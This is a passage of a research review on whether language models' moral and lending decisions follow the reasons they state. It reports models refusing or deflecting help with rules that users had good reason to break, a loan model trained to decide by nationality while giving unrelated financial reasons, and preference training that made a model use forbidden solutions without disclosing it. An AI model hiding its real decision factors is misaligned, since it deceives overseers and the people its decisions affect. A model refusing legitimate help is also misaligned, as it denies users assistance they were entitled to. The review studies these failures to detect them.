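Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found, by contrast, that irrelevant details changed models' choices. They put a short story about an unrelated experience, such as a bad smell or a pleasant picnic, before a choice between two actions. After an unpleasant story, the models became less likely to choose the action that followed a common moral rule. For Llama-3.2-3B, this likelihood fell by more than 30 per cent on average, even in scenarios with an obvious right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

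The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain this. Shaw and colleagues used emotional stories instead of remarks about the weather. Three of their four main models were small, with about 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the largest effect came from one of these. They also made the models choose A or B immediately and measured the probability of each letter, so they could detect shifts too small to change a verdict. Tennant and colleagues let large models reason before answering. When Shaw and colleagues turned on reasoning, it reduced the distractors' effect in the clear scenarios but did not eliminate it.

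Model size alone is unlikely to explain this, because Shaw and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were sometimes more sensitive. GPT-4.1, their one large model, showed no significant effect in several tests but did show one in the clear scenarios. Testing both kinds of distractor on the same models in the same format would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody has done this yet.

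The 30 per cent figure also overstates the role of emotion. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered Llama's probability of making the moral choice too. In the clear scenarios, the largest average fall from an unpleasant story, compared with a neutral one, was a little over 10 per cent. Much of the 30 per cent may therefore come from adding a story of any kind.

Qwen3-4B, one of the small models, treated the distractor as relevant information. In its reasoning, it wrote that the user's earlier experience with a dirty roommate might have put them in a bad mood and affected what they would do. That would be sensible to consider when predicting the user's behavior, but the question was what to choose. Shaw and colleagues think models may confuse the two tasks because their initial training rewards them for predicting text.

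### Changing what ought to matter

A model that always gave the same verdict would pass every test with irrelevant changes, so the design also includes relevant ones. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made such changes to dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims members of the user's family. These changes made nearly all of the 22 models they tested more likely to favor breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

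Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. People responded most to family ties (a shift of 12.2 points) and least to the benefits (8.3), whereas most of the models responded most to the benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did, so that agreement would have been a poor guide to how the models' judgements varied.

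A shift can show that a model is tracking a justifying factor only once someone has said what the justifying factors are. Describing a hostage's screams, for example, does not increase the number of hostages or the harm they face. A utilitarian could call the description a distractor, while someone who thinks that compassion reveals moral reasons could say it helps the reader see what is at stake. Sauter and Schirmer count it as morally relevant context. Shaw and colleagues count an unrelated bad smell as irrelevant, though they admit that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. Researchers who disagree about the intended criterion can therefore interpret the same shift as competence or as bias.

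### Consistency tests

Consistency tests try to avoid this problem by checking whether a system's decisions fit together, which researchers can do without knowing which decisions are right. If a model calls an action permissible and then forbids it after a change of punctuation, at least one answer is wrong on any sensible moral theory.

Libert and colleagues tested nine models as agents in three invented situations. In one, the agent monitored a chemical plant with a developing leak and had to choose whether to intervene before the legal review was finished. In another, it could recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it chose between giving a prospective bank customer details of the bank's data policy and giving only a link. Each situation had five wordings at each of five levels of severity, and the researchers ran each of these 25 versions 100 times.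 This extends the four-cell design, with wording as the irrelevant feature and severity as the relevant one.

At one level of severity, two wordings of the same situation produced choice rates that differed by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. With 100 runs of each version, chance cannot account for gaps this large.

The models did better on *monotonicity*, which requires the rate of choosing an option to move in only one direction as the situation becomes more severe. Libert and colleagues measure it by dividing the net change from the mildest level to the most severe by the total movement between levels, with a correction for noise. If an agent recommended the upgrade in 90, 70, 40, 20 and 5 per cent of runs as the price rose, the net change and the total movement would both be 85 points, and the score would be 1. If the second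 and third rates were swapped, the total movement would be 145 points and the score about 0.59. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and situation scored below 0.9. The average rates therefore generally moved in one direction as severity increased, even though the results for individual wordings could differ greatly from that pattern.

A system can pass both tests by always making the same choice. In the chemical plant, several smaller models made the same choice however bad the leak became, and they scored highly. That may have been defensible, since they did change their choice when extra information settled the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less flexible about the data policy. It always chose to give the details, and it sometimes kept to that choice after the reason for it had gone, when it had learned that the documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the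 policy online.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether language models' moral choices are *transitive*. If one act is morally worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first should be worse than the third. Otherwise no ranking of the acts from worst to least bad can explain the choices. They paired violations of seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, and asked five models which violation in each of the 21 pairs was worse. They used vignettes at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

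In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices were consistent with a single ranking when the researchers counted any option with a probability of at least one half as its choice. Only 8 sets were when every choice needed a probability of at least 0.9. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' rankings are mostly weak or unstable. Even so, 36 sets is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but their 21 pairs can be decided in 2<sup>21</sup> ways, so a system that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking about once in 416 attempts.

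The ranking need not come from moral considerations, though. If the principles always appear in the same sequence and a system always picks the first option, its choices will be perfectly transitive, and swapping the options will exactly reverse the ranking. Grok came close to this in one set, where swapping the options reversed most of its ranking and moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad. Changing the order changed the ranking, or the places where transitivity failed, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity.

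Averaging can make the choices look more orderly than they are. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all severities and both orders, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of them, that ranking did not match the one in any of the separate sets. All five models answered without reasoning first, so the study does not show whether reasoning would have helped.

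Wasson and colleagues say that transitivity is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of moral weighing. The tidiness system, for example, could consistently rank every applicant from neatest to messiest and still be using the wrong feature. Failing a consistency test counts against a system whatever its criterion, but passing one shows only that its decisions are consistent. To find out whether those decisions depend on payslips or tidiness, the bank still has to test cases where the two point to different decisions.

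### When one change brings others

All these tests assume that researchers can change one feature without changing others, which is often impossible. Crossing out words makes a loan application untidy, but it may also make a figure illegible or suggest that the applicant altered it. A lender that refuses the application might be reacting to any of these effects, and signs of alteration would be a good reason for suspicion.

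The studies of moral judgement have the same problem. One edit by van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the narrator admit, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way." They acknowledge that edits like this combine new evidence with persuasive presentation, so a changed verdict may be reasonable. Another edit had the narrator say that they had done nothing wrong, which made the models slightly more likely to blame them. We cannot tell whether the models responded to the narrator's tone or to what the remark revealed about the narrator's character.

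Their result about point of view is also hard to interpret. Rewriting the original first-person posts in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts, but rewriting them in the first person without the forum's special vocabulary changed 21.3 per cent. Most of the effect therefore appeared without a change in point of view. Removing the forum's vocabulary, the new wording or the instructions that went with each format may have caused it.

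Comparisons like this are also the best answer to the objection. A researcher can compare the main edit with a control edit that has the same side effects but leaves the feature of interest alone. Shaw and colleagues used neutral stories as this control. A researcher can also change the same feature in several ways that have different side effects. The bank could make forms untidy with uneven margins, poor handwriting or a coffee stain. Poor handwriting might make a figure hard to read and a stain might suggest carelessness, but if approvals fall by the same amount each time, untidiness itself is the most likely cause.

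People should also check the edits. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edited posts and judged that every one kept the central conflict, and that 94 had no unintended changes or awkward wording. Such a check catches only side effects that readers notice, and a model may respond to others.

Finally, the bank can compare a lender's decisions on the invented files with its decisions on real ones. An untidy form with perfect payslips may be so unusual that a lender handles it oddly, or even suspects a test. The bank's original file has only 40 cases in which tidiness and payslips point to different decisions, too few for precise estimates, and some of those applicants will have had misleading documents. But if a lender follows the payslips in the invented files and tidiness in the real ones, the bank has a good reason to distrust its test.

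## When recognised or stated reasons do not drive the decision

Unlike a printed scorecard, a language model can write about reasons, but those reasons may not drive its decisions. It may explain exactly what is wrong with a rule and still refuse to help anyone break it. It may also reject a loan applicant and cite his debts, even though it would have rejected him without them.

### Refusing to help people break unjust rules

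Pattison and colleagues define *blind refusal* as refusing to help people break a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible. To measure it, they wrote 1,290 short requests from invented users who want help getting round a rule, such as a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. In the control requests, the rule is just, a legitimate body applies it fairly, and the user has no special excuse. The other requests fall into four families: the body behind the rule has no right to impose it, the rule itself is indefensible, the authorities apply a reasonable rule unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason to be an exception. The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs.

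The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations from seven model families, where a configuration is one model with its reasoning mode on or off. An answer counted as help only if it contained advice the user could follow to get round the rule. Sympathy, general information and suggestions of other routes counted as deflection. The table gives percentages of responses.

| Response | User had good reason not to comply | User had no good reason |
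|---|---|---|
| Gave usable help | 24.6 | 4.2 |
| Refused or deflected | 75.4 | 95.8 |
| Engaged with the reasons against complying | 57.5 | 4.5 |

The gap of about 20 points in the first row shows that the models were sensitive to some difference between the two groups of requests, but not that they were tracking whether the rule deserved compliance. The two groups contain different stories about different people, and the control requests were written under instructions not to make the user too sympathetic. A model that helped sympathetic users more often would therefore also produce a gap. A four-cell version of the study would give the same user, with the same hardships, a fair rule in one request and an unfair one in another.

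The models also differed widely. The GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7 and 10.8 per cent of the requests that deserved help. Grok-4 helped with 58.0 per cent, but also with 33.5 per cent of the control requests. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok-4 does not distinguish just rules from unjust ones. That is too strong, because its gap of 24.5 percentage points is larger than the average gap. Grok-4 does look less discriminating when we compare odds, since its odds of helping were 2.7 times as high when the user had good reason not to comply, compared with 7.4 times for all the models together.

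The third row is the evidence that models recognise reasons they do not act on. Among the refusals and deflections, 56.5 per cent engaged with the reasons against complying. The figures imply that about 43 per cent of all responses engaged and refused, and about 15 per cent engaged and helped. The models helped in about 26 per cent of the responses that engaged with the reasons and about 23 per cent of those that did not. The difference should be larger if recognising the reasons strongly influenced the decision. However, these figures pool all 18 configurations, so a model that often helped without discussing the rule could hide a stronger link in the others.

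### Bad cases, a lenient judge or a deliberate policy

Some of the study's requests may be flawed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote them, and language models given other prompts screened them, rejecting any case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. Two reviewers passed 98 per cent of the 200 requests they checked, but some of the definitions behind the requests are odd. The family of justified exceptions includes breaking both the letter and the spirit of a rule, as when a driver speeds through a school zone because he is late for work. A model ought to refuse to help with that. The screening should have removed such requests, but any that survived would make the models look worse than they are. Models helped least with the exceptions family, at 22.7 per cent, compared with 32.9 per cent when the authority was illegitimate.

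Some refusals may also have been unrelated to the rule. The screening flagged 57.4 per cent of the requests as needing knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to break into computers. The models still refused or deflected the remaining requests 59.6 per cent of the time, and the gap between the two groups rose to 33.3 points. Danger therefore explains part of the pattern but not most of these refusals.

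The figure for engagement is less reliable than the figure for help. GPT-5.4 classified the responses without being shown which model had written them. Two people who checked 200 of its classifications agreed closely with it about which responses helped, but it classified responses as engaging noticeably more often than they did. The study also defines engagement broadly, counting any response that treats whether the rule deserves compliance as an open question, even if the response then decides in favour of the rule. Some of the 43 per cent that engaged and refused must have considered the user's argument and rejected it, so the share that accepted the argument and refused anyway is smaller than 43 per cent, though the study does not report it.

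A developer might also want these refusals. A chatbot gets only one side of a dispute and cannot check whether the landlord's rule discriminates against families. Its answer will go to everyone who sends a similar story, including people who invented theirs. A model could refuse for these reasons even if it accepts that nobody has to obey an unjust rule. It would then be following an intended criterion, but a different one from the one the researchers had in mind, like a bank clerk who refuses a loan to an applicant he thinks deserves it because she lacks documents the bank requires.

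The models helped with about 40 per cent of the requests that deserved help and needed no dangerous knowledge, which does not fit a ban on helping with any rule-breaking. A policy of caution about unverified stories fits better, and it predicts that models would help more often if the user attached good evidence, such as the text of the rule and a court judgment against it. If the evidence made no difference, a habit left by safety training, like the refusal triggers discussed earlier, would be a more likely explanation. Such a habit could make a model refuse even a request it judged harmless, because models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, according to work that Pattison and colleagues cite.

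### Whether models notice what matters

The users in that study mostly tell the model why the rule does not deserve compliance. The screening required that a careful reader be able to tell this from the message alone. If the model engages with a reason the user has just explained, that is weak evidence that it would have found the reason in a less helpful description.

Kilov and colleagues tested this by comparing six models with members of the public on two sets of twelve scenarios. The first set came from published research. The second came from unpublished stories, rewritten to remove morally loaded words and to hide the relevant features among irrelevant details. About 590 people compared the answers to each set in pairs, judging, among other things, which answer better identified the morally important features. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system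 a score such that judges prefer system A to system B with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>), where *a* and *b* are the systems' scores. They set the public's score at zero.

On the published scenarios, four of the six models did significantly better than the public at identifying the important features, and none did worse. On the new scenarios, none did better and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so judges would prefer its answer to the public's about 53 per cent of the time on the published scenarios and 41 per cent on the new ones. For the other two models that did worse, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, the figures on the new scenarios were about 45 and 47 per cent. These deficits are real but modest. All six models could still attach sensible reasons to the features they had picked out, and they reached conclusions that judges liked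 as much as the public's.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer. That cannot explain the reversal, since they did the same with the published scenarios. A more serious problem is that the judges were ordinary people, who did not rate professional philosophers' answers above the public's on any measure. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this, or the judges were responding to how natural an answer sounded. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the judges.

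Zhu and Lazar (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* Their reply is partly a criticism of Lazar's own earlier work, since he co-authored the studies by Kilov and colleagues and Pattison and colleagues. They re-examine MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote *rubrics*, lists of the points that a good analysis should cover. When models wrote ordinary answers, they covered roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the rubrics. Zhu and Lazar thought this was a poor test of what models notice, because a good answer leaves out many things its author has considered, so they asked the models to write rubrics instead. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of three leading models captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the considerations in the philosophers' rubrics.

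Much smaller models did almost as well, scoring 81.2 to 86.2 per cent, although their ordinary answers had scored under 60. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that small models have the moral knowledge too. It could also mean that the measure is too lenient to distinguish strong models from weak ones. A rubric earns credit for including a point that a philosopher also listed, but loses none for including points that do not matter. A long list of considerations that arise in most dilemmas, such as honesty, consent and harm to third parties, would therefore score well. Scoring each rubric against the philosophers' rubric for a different dilemma could help check this.

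The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kilov and colleagues asked models to separate relevant considerations from irrelevant ones, whereas a model can capture the philosophers' considerations just by including them somewhere in its list. The dilemmas in MoReBench are also carefully edited, like the published scenarios on which models had previously done well. The leading models in the reply are newer than the six in the original study, so some of the difference may be due to progress. Zhu and Lazar did not test their models on the scenarios with buried features, and they accept that a model that writes good rubrics may still fail when it has to discern for itself what matters. Models can evidently name the relevant considerations when a case is laid out for them, as it was in the users' messages in the study of blind refusal. Failure to notice those considerations is therefore unlikely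 to explain most of the refusals in that study.

### A loan for every Canadian

Researchers have also deliberately produced the opposite failure, in which a model gives a respectable reason but follows a different one. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small public chat model, to recommend approving or rejecting invented loan applicants. Each applicant had an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and yearly expenses. The model wrote out its reasoning and then its recommendation. Training rewarded it for recommending approval for every Canadian and rejection for every American, but neither rewarded nor penalised what it said about nationality.

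After about 150 training steps, the model followed the nationality rule in about 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. Its reasoning contained the word "Canadian" or "American" 43.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as before training, and usually only when summarising the application.

In one pair of loan applications, the applicant was a 65-year-old administrator with a degree who earned $63,265, spent $64,355 and wanted to borrow $5,000. The model approved the loan when he was Canadian, writing that his deficit was too small to be a major concern, but rejected him when he was American, writing that the same deficit made the risk of default relatively high. Someone who saw only one of the applications would find either explanation reasonable.

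The researchers then tested whether the written reasoning affected the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and had the model produce a new recommendation. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same. The model mostly followed its own reasoning, even when the application now called for the opposite verdict. The researchers concluded that nationality affected the recommendation mainly through the reasoning.

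A critic replied that this gives the reasoning too much credit. On his interpretation, the model decides as soon as it sees the nationality, writes an excuse, and then uses the excuse as a convenient place to look up the decision when it gives a recommendation. He predicted that with longer or more varied training the model would learn to ignore the excuse and use the nationality directly. Others pointed out that the reasoning often ended with a remark like "the applicant is likely to repay on time", so it is not surprising that the recommendation agreed with it.

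The researchers accepted that the text worked like a stored copy of the decision, but answered that this was still how the model had learned to do the task. They also tried the critic's suggestion of letting the model add to the old reasoning before it answered, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75 per cent. In one case the model had listed the applicant's financial difficulties, then added that his income was relatively high, and approved him. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only about 37 per cent of recommendations stayed the same. When the model could write more, it tended to return to the verdict associated with the applicant's nationality.

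This supports the critic's view that nationality came first and the financial argument followed, but it does not test his prediction about longer training. The experiment was preliminary and used one small chat model on a task that needs no reasoning, so it cannot show how often larger models do this in ordinary use. This model may also have had difficulty learning to state the rule, because reward can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, and it had never cited nationality as a reason.

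The researchers got similar results with other rules, including some that a lender might openly defend, such as favouring certain occupations. The results for one rule show how hard it is to detect an honest explanation automatically. The researchers rewarded the model for approving people who spent more than they earned. The model kept discussing income and expenses, as it always had, so the language model that checked its explanations counted it as stating the rule. But its arguments were inconsistent from one applicant to the next, and mentioning income and expenses did not reveal that overspending now counted in an applicant's favour.

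### Carrying a decision and disclosing its cause

The dispute over the loan model is partly about what it means for reasoning to be *faithful*, the usual word for reasoning that reflects how a model reached its answer. *CASE* (2026), a proposal for making models more faithful, defines a process as faithful when the application *z* affects the decision *y* only through the written reasoning *x*. In symbols, *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*), so anyone who has read the reasoning could predict the decision just as well without the application. The loan model comes fairly close to meeting this condition, since changing the application while keeping the reasoning usually did not change the decision, but its output never explained why Americans did not get loans.

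A similar experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in 2025 met the condition completely. Their model had to rewrite each applicant's profile without mentioning nationality, and then decide from the rewritten profile alone. It learned to describe applicants of one nationality favourably and those of the other unfavourably, so nationality affected its decisions only through a text that did not mention it.

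Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a stricter standard with four requirements. (*Chain of thought* means the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) First, each step must make a difference to the answer. Second, the answer must depend on the reasoning as a whole. Third, the reasoning must be complete, disclosing every factor that was critical to the decision, though not every internal computation. Fourth, the reasoning must be sound by ordinary standards such as logic. They waver on this last requirement, since a model that reasons badly could report its bad reasoning faithfully. The loan model's explanations largely meet the first two requirements but fail on completeness, the requirement that matters to a rejected American.

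### Explanations that earn approval

The loan model had no incentive to hide anything. Commercial models often have one, because part of their training rewards answers that people or reward models rate highly. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) investigated how this affects explanations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems, each with a "math book" of solved problems that included the one it had to answer, and told it not to use the solutions. In a second task, they told the model to fill a gap in a sentence about someone with a particular job by choosing "his" or "her", without relying on stereotypes about the job.

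To test whether the model had used the forbidden information, they ran each question again without it. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, and the job with a neutral word such as "person". They called an explanation unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was present and did not report using it.

The researchers then trained the model on its own answers, using a reward model, which scores only the text, to choose which ones it should imitate. Correct answers that did not mention the solutions scored high and correct answers that mentioned using them scored lower, so the training favoured cheating without disclosing it. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations before and after training with two reward models, both for a single answer and for the majority of sixteen.

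| Task | Before training | Trained with the smaller reward model | Trained with the larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, single answer | 24.4 | 28.3 | 24.8 |
| Algebra, majority of 16 | 27.6 | 35.8 | 39.0 |
| Pronouns, single answer | 13.7 | 13.7 | 20.0 |
| Pronouns, majority of 16 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 26.0 |

In the worst case the rate doubled, but in three of the eight comparisons it hardly changed. The study shows that training on preferences can make explanations less faithful, and that the effect depends on the reward model and the task. The rates are probably overestimates, because replacing one solution with another can change an answer by distracting the model, and the method would then count a faithful explanation as unfaithful. This problem affects the rates both before and after training, so the increases are more informative than the rates themselves.

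Ferreira and colleagues also tried a remedy. Whenever removing the forbidden information changed the model's answer, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used that information, and then had the reward model score the response. The reward model could then penalise the cheating. Training with these scores produced fewer unfaithful explanations than ordinary preference training in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the worst case in their table, one version of the method cut the rate from 26.0 to 11.1 per cent. But the researchers had to know in advance which information the model might misuse, so that they could remove it from the question.

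### When written reasoning can be relied on

A common test of faithfulness puts the answer in the question as a hint and checks whether the model mentions it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such a hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. They also describe models that write down a wrong intermediate result and then use the correct one without comment, so the answer cannot have come from the written steps alone. In one example, a model writes 16 for the long side of a triangle and then continues with the correct value, 13.

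Zaman and Srivastava caution that hint tests can overstate the problem. For example, a model might work out the answer properly and use the hint only to check it, so leaving the hint out of its written reasoning would be a small omission. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. That is a fair reason for caution in a hospital, but it does not show how common the problem is. They have better evidence that people rely on written reasoning too readily. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and in 21.7 per cent the main method or a safety claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

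How far a model's reasoning can be trusted seems to depend on whether the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model could not do the task without it. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues of "performative" reasoning, which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and concludes that the reasoning's causal role depends on the task's difficulty. This fits the loan experiment, where the model could get the verdict from a single word and did not need an argument.

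*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link between whether a model's answer is correct and whether its explanation is faithful. One of the paper's measures of unfaithfulness, for the step that gives the final answer, rises with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. This seems to conflict with the idea that reasoning is more faithful on hard tasks, but both can be true if a hard calculation often leaves the model certain of the result, while an easy question about a borderline case leaves it uncertain.

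None of these measures is a standard for checking the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that alter the written reasoning with tests that make the model forget the knowledge behind a step, and finds that the results are related but asymmetric. It also points out that experiments where researchers claim to know the true explanation are tied to particular artificial tasks.

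*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes what may be the most practical test for a lender. The tester changes the factors that the model's reasoning called decisive and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. Suppose the loan model rejects an American, and its stated reason is that he spends more than he earns. The tester raises his income until he has a comfortable surplus. The model would almost certainly still reject him, which would show that the deficit was not the reason. This is the four-cell design again, except that the factor to vary comes from the model's reasoning. The test catches a stated reason that did not affect the decision, but it can miss a real reason that the model left out. A model that rejected only applicants who were both American and in deficit, but mentioned only the deficit, would pass unless the tester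 also changed the nationality.

### Whether a sound justification is enough

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that people who look for a system's real reasons are asking for the wrong thing. They begin with LIME, a program that explains the decisions of opaque models. If a model refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a simple formula that would also have refused him and reports how much weight the formula gives to his income and his debts. The next applicant would get a different formula. LIME provides a rationalisation of the decision, although it appears to offer the motivating reason.

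They propose asking for normative reasons instead. A system is *justifiable* if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms, and they argue that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They compare this to a court appeal, where the appeal judge takes the trial judge's written reasons as given and asks whether they are sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but legally that makes no difference. Requiring a justification is also useful because it commits the decision-maker to a claim that other people can challenge.

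The loan model is a hard case for this view. An appeal judge who read the files would find a respectable reason for refusing the American, who spends more than he earns, and another for lending to the Canadian, whose deficit is small. Only someone who compared the two files would see the problem. Babic and colleagues can accept this, because they want justifications to cover the overall pattern of outcomes and the process behind it as well as single decisions. They suggest, for instance, that we might want a patient's race never to enter into decisions about organ transplants, whatever the consequences. But whether race entered into a decision depends on what caused it, so anyone who includes such a commitment in the justification has to find out, at least, which features change the decision.

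Two more of their examples support this point. In a footnote, they accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal, however good the trial judge's written reasons were. They also imagine a transparent formula for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors properly but also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use this example to show that understanding a system does not always increase trust, but it also shows that learning what influences a system's decisions can be a good reason to stop trusting it.

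They could answer that bribery is, as they say, an extreme exception, and that the pattern of outcomes would reveal the rule about sports cars. That answer works as long as the irrelevant feature has made a difference to the outcomes. But suppose every American in a bank's records had spent too much to repay a loan and every Canadian could easily afford one. A lender that looked only at nationality would have made the same decisions as one that looked at finances. Each decision and the overall pattern would have a sound justification. Justifiability therefore cannot distinguish the two lenders. Only the other condition, reliability, could do so, and a perfect record does not establish it.

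Babic and colleagues point out that doctors trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. They are right that trust does not require a complete explanation. But this trust rests on clinical trials, which compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not, and so separate the drug's effect from everything that usually accompanies taking it. A bank could trust an opaque lender on the same kind of evidence, by testing it on Americans who can repay and Canadians who cannot.

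They also remark that we ask about people's motives to decide whether to trust them in future, whereas machines have no readily discernible motives and are "only useful or not useful". The bank needs to know what the lender will do with next year's applicants, but it does not need to attribute motives to the lender. A justification that did not influence this year's decisions is no evidence of what the lender will do next year.

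A sound justification may be enough to judge a decision that a lender has already made. If an American applicant cannot repay, refusing him is correct whatever the lender's motive, just as the shopkeeper's fair price is fair whatever his motive. But the applicant can still object that a Canadian with the same income and expenses got the loan, and the justification does not resolve that objection.

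## What behavioural tests cannot settle

A bank that varies tidiness and payslips separately can find out which of them its lender follows. But payslips are only signs of the ability to repay, and the bank can test the lender on only so many files. Two arguments build on these facts. One, from research on chimpanzees, is that experiments cannot distinguish responding to a hidden factor from responding to the cues that reveal it. The other, a theorem about testing AI systems, implies that a perfect test record does not show how a system behaves when nobody is testing it.

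### Chimpanzees and what their rivals can see

Psychologists have asked since 1978 whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others, an ability they call *mindreading*. A chimpanzee that leaves food alone when a stronger rival is looking at it may understand that the rival sees the food, or it may have learned only that rivals go for food they are facing.

*Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes an influential experiment by Hare and colleagues (2001). A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of an enclosure while a person hid food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers. The subordinate could always watch, but the dominant could watch only if its door was open. The experimenters then let both animals in, the subordinate first. The subordinate was more likely to get the food if the dominant's door had been closed. It also did better when the dominant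 that came in was not the one that had watched.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that the subordinate could behave this way without any concept of seeing or knowing. It might expect a rival that was present and facing the food to go after it, and a rival that was absent to leave it alone. The same rule would explain its response to the swapped dominant. They argued that better controls would not help, because anything an experimenter does to change what the rival has seen also changes something the subordinate can observe.

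The philosopher Robert Lurz later made the argument more precise. Its steps are:

1. An animal cannot perceive another's mental state directly, so if it attributes one, it must rely on observable cues.
2. For every hypothesis on which the animal goes from the cues to a mental state and from there to a prediction, there is therefore a rival on which it goes straight from the cues to the prediction.
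3. The hypothesis and its rival predict the same behaviour.
4. So no experiment that relies on such cues can favour the hypothesis over its rival.

Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, describes Lurz's method for constructing a rival to the claim that an animal expects some behaviour because it attributes a mental state. The method replaces the mental state in the claim with the observable cues on which the animal would base the attribution. The result is a *complementary proxy hypothesis*, and the method works for any claim about tracking. If the claim is that a lender approves people who can repay, the rival is that it approves people with high incomes on their payslips and no missed payments in their bank records.

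Povinelli and Vonk also think the rival account, in which chimpanzees reason only about behaviour, is simpler. In their view, a chimpanzee does more than react to stimuli, because it can form an abstract category such as "threat display" and predict what usually follows one. They argue that a mindreading chimpanzee would need the same categories to infer mental states from, so adding mindreading complicates the account without explaining any more behaviour. They suggest that humans evolved the habit of explaining behaviour by mental states on top of an older system that chimpanzees share. If so, chimpanzees would do many of the things people do without reading minds, and people would find it hard not to see mindreading in them.

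### Testing the premises

The first premise is hard to deny because mindreading is not telepathy, as Halina (2015) points out in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*. The second premise follows from the first, provided that the rival explanation includes every cue the animal would use.

Whether the third premise is true depends on when the sceptic lists the cues. An experiment that Povinelli and colleagues published in 1990, which Heyes also describes, shows why. Chimpanzees chose between cups that two people pointed at. One person, the Knower, had been in the room when a trainer hid the food, and the other, the Guesser, had come in afterwards. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower. They might have understood who had seen the food, or just learned to trust whoever had been present.

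The researchers then kept both people in the room but put a bag over the Guesser's head. A chimpanzee that trusted whoever had been present would have no reason to prefer either person, while one that understood seeing should have preferred the Knower immediately. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees chose the Knower's cup more often, but in the first five they did no better than chance. Heyes suggests that they learned a new cue, the absence of a bag, during the test.

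Contrary to the third premise, this experiment separated a mindreading hypothesis from a rival with a fixed list of cues. The result favoured the rival. If the chimpanzees had chosen correctly from the first trial, a sceptic could have added bags to the list and said that the chimpanzees already knew how people with covered heads behave. No result can refute a hypothesis that allows such additions, but the hypothesis does not predict any result in advance either. Halina makes this complaint about the behaviour-reading hypothesis, citing Fletcher and Carruthers, who say that it can "predict" new findings only after researchers have discovered them.

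Suppose a bank's lender has only ever seen payslips and bank records, and the bank adds a letter in which an employer confirms that the applicant is about to lose her job. A lender with a fixed rule about payslips and bank records will ignore the letter. If the lender refuses the loan because of the letter, that rule cannot explain the decision. Someone could still claim that the lender has a rule about letters, but they would have to explain where that rule came from.

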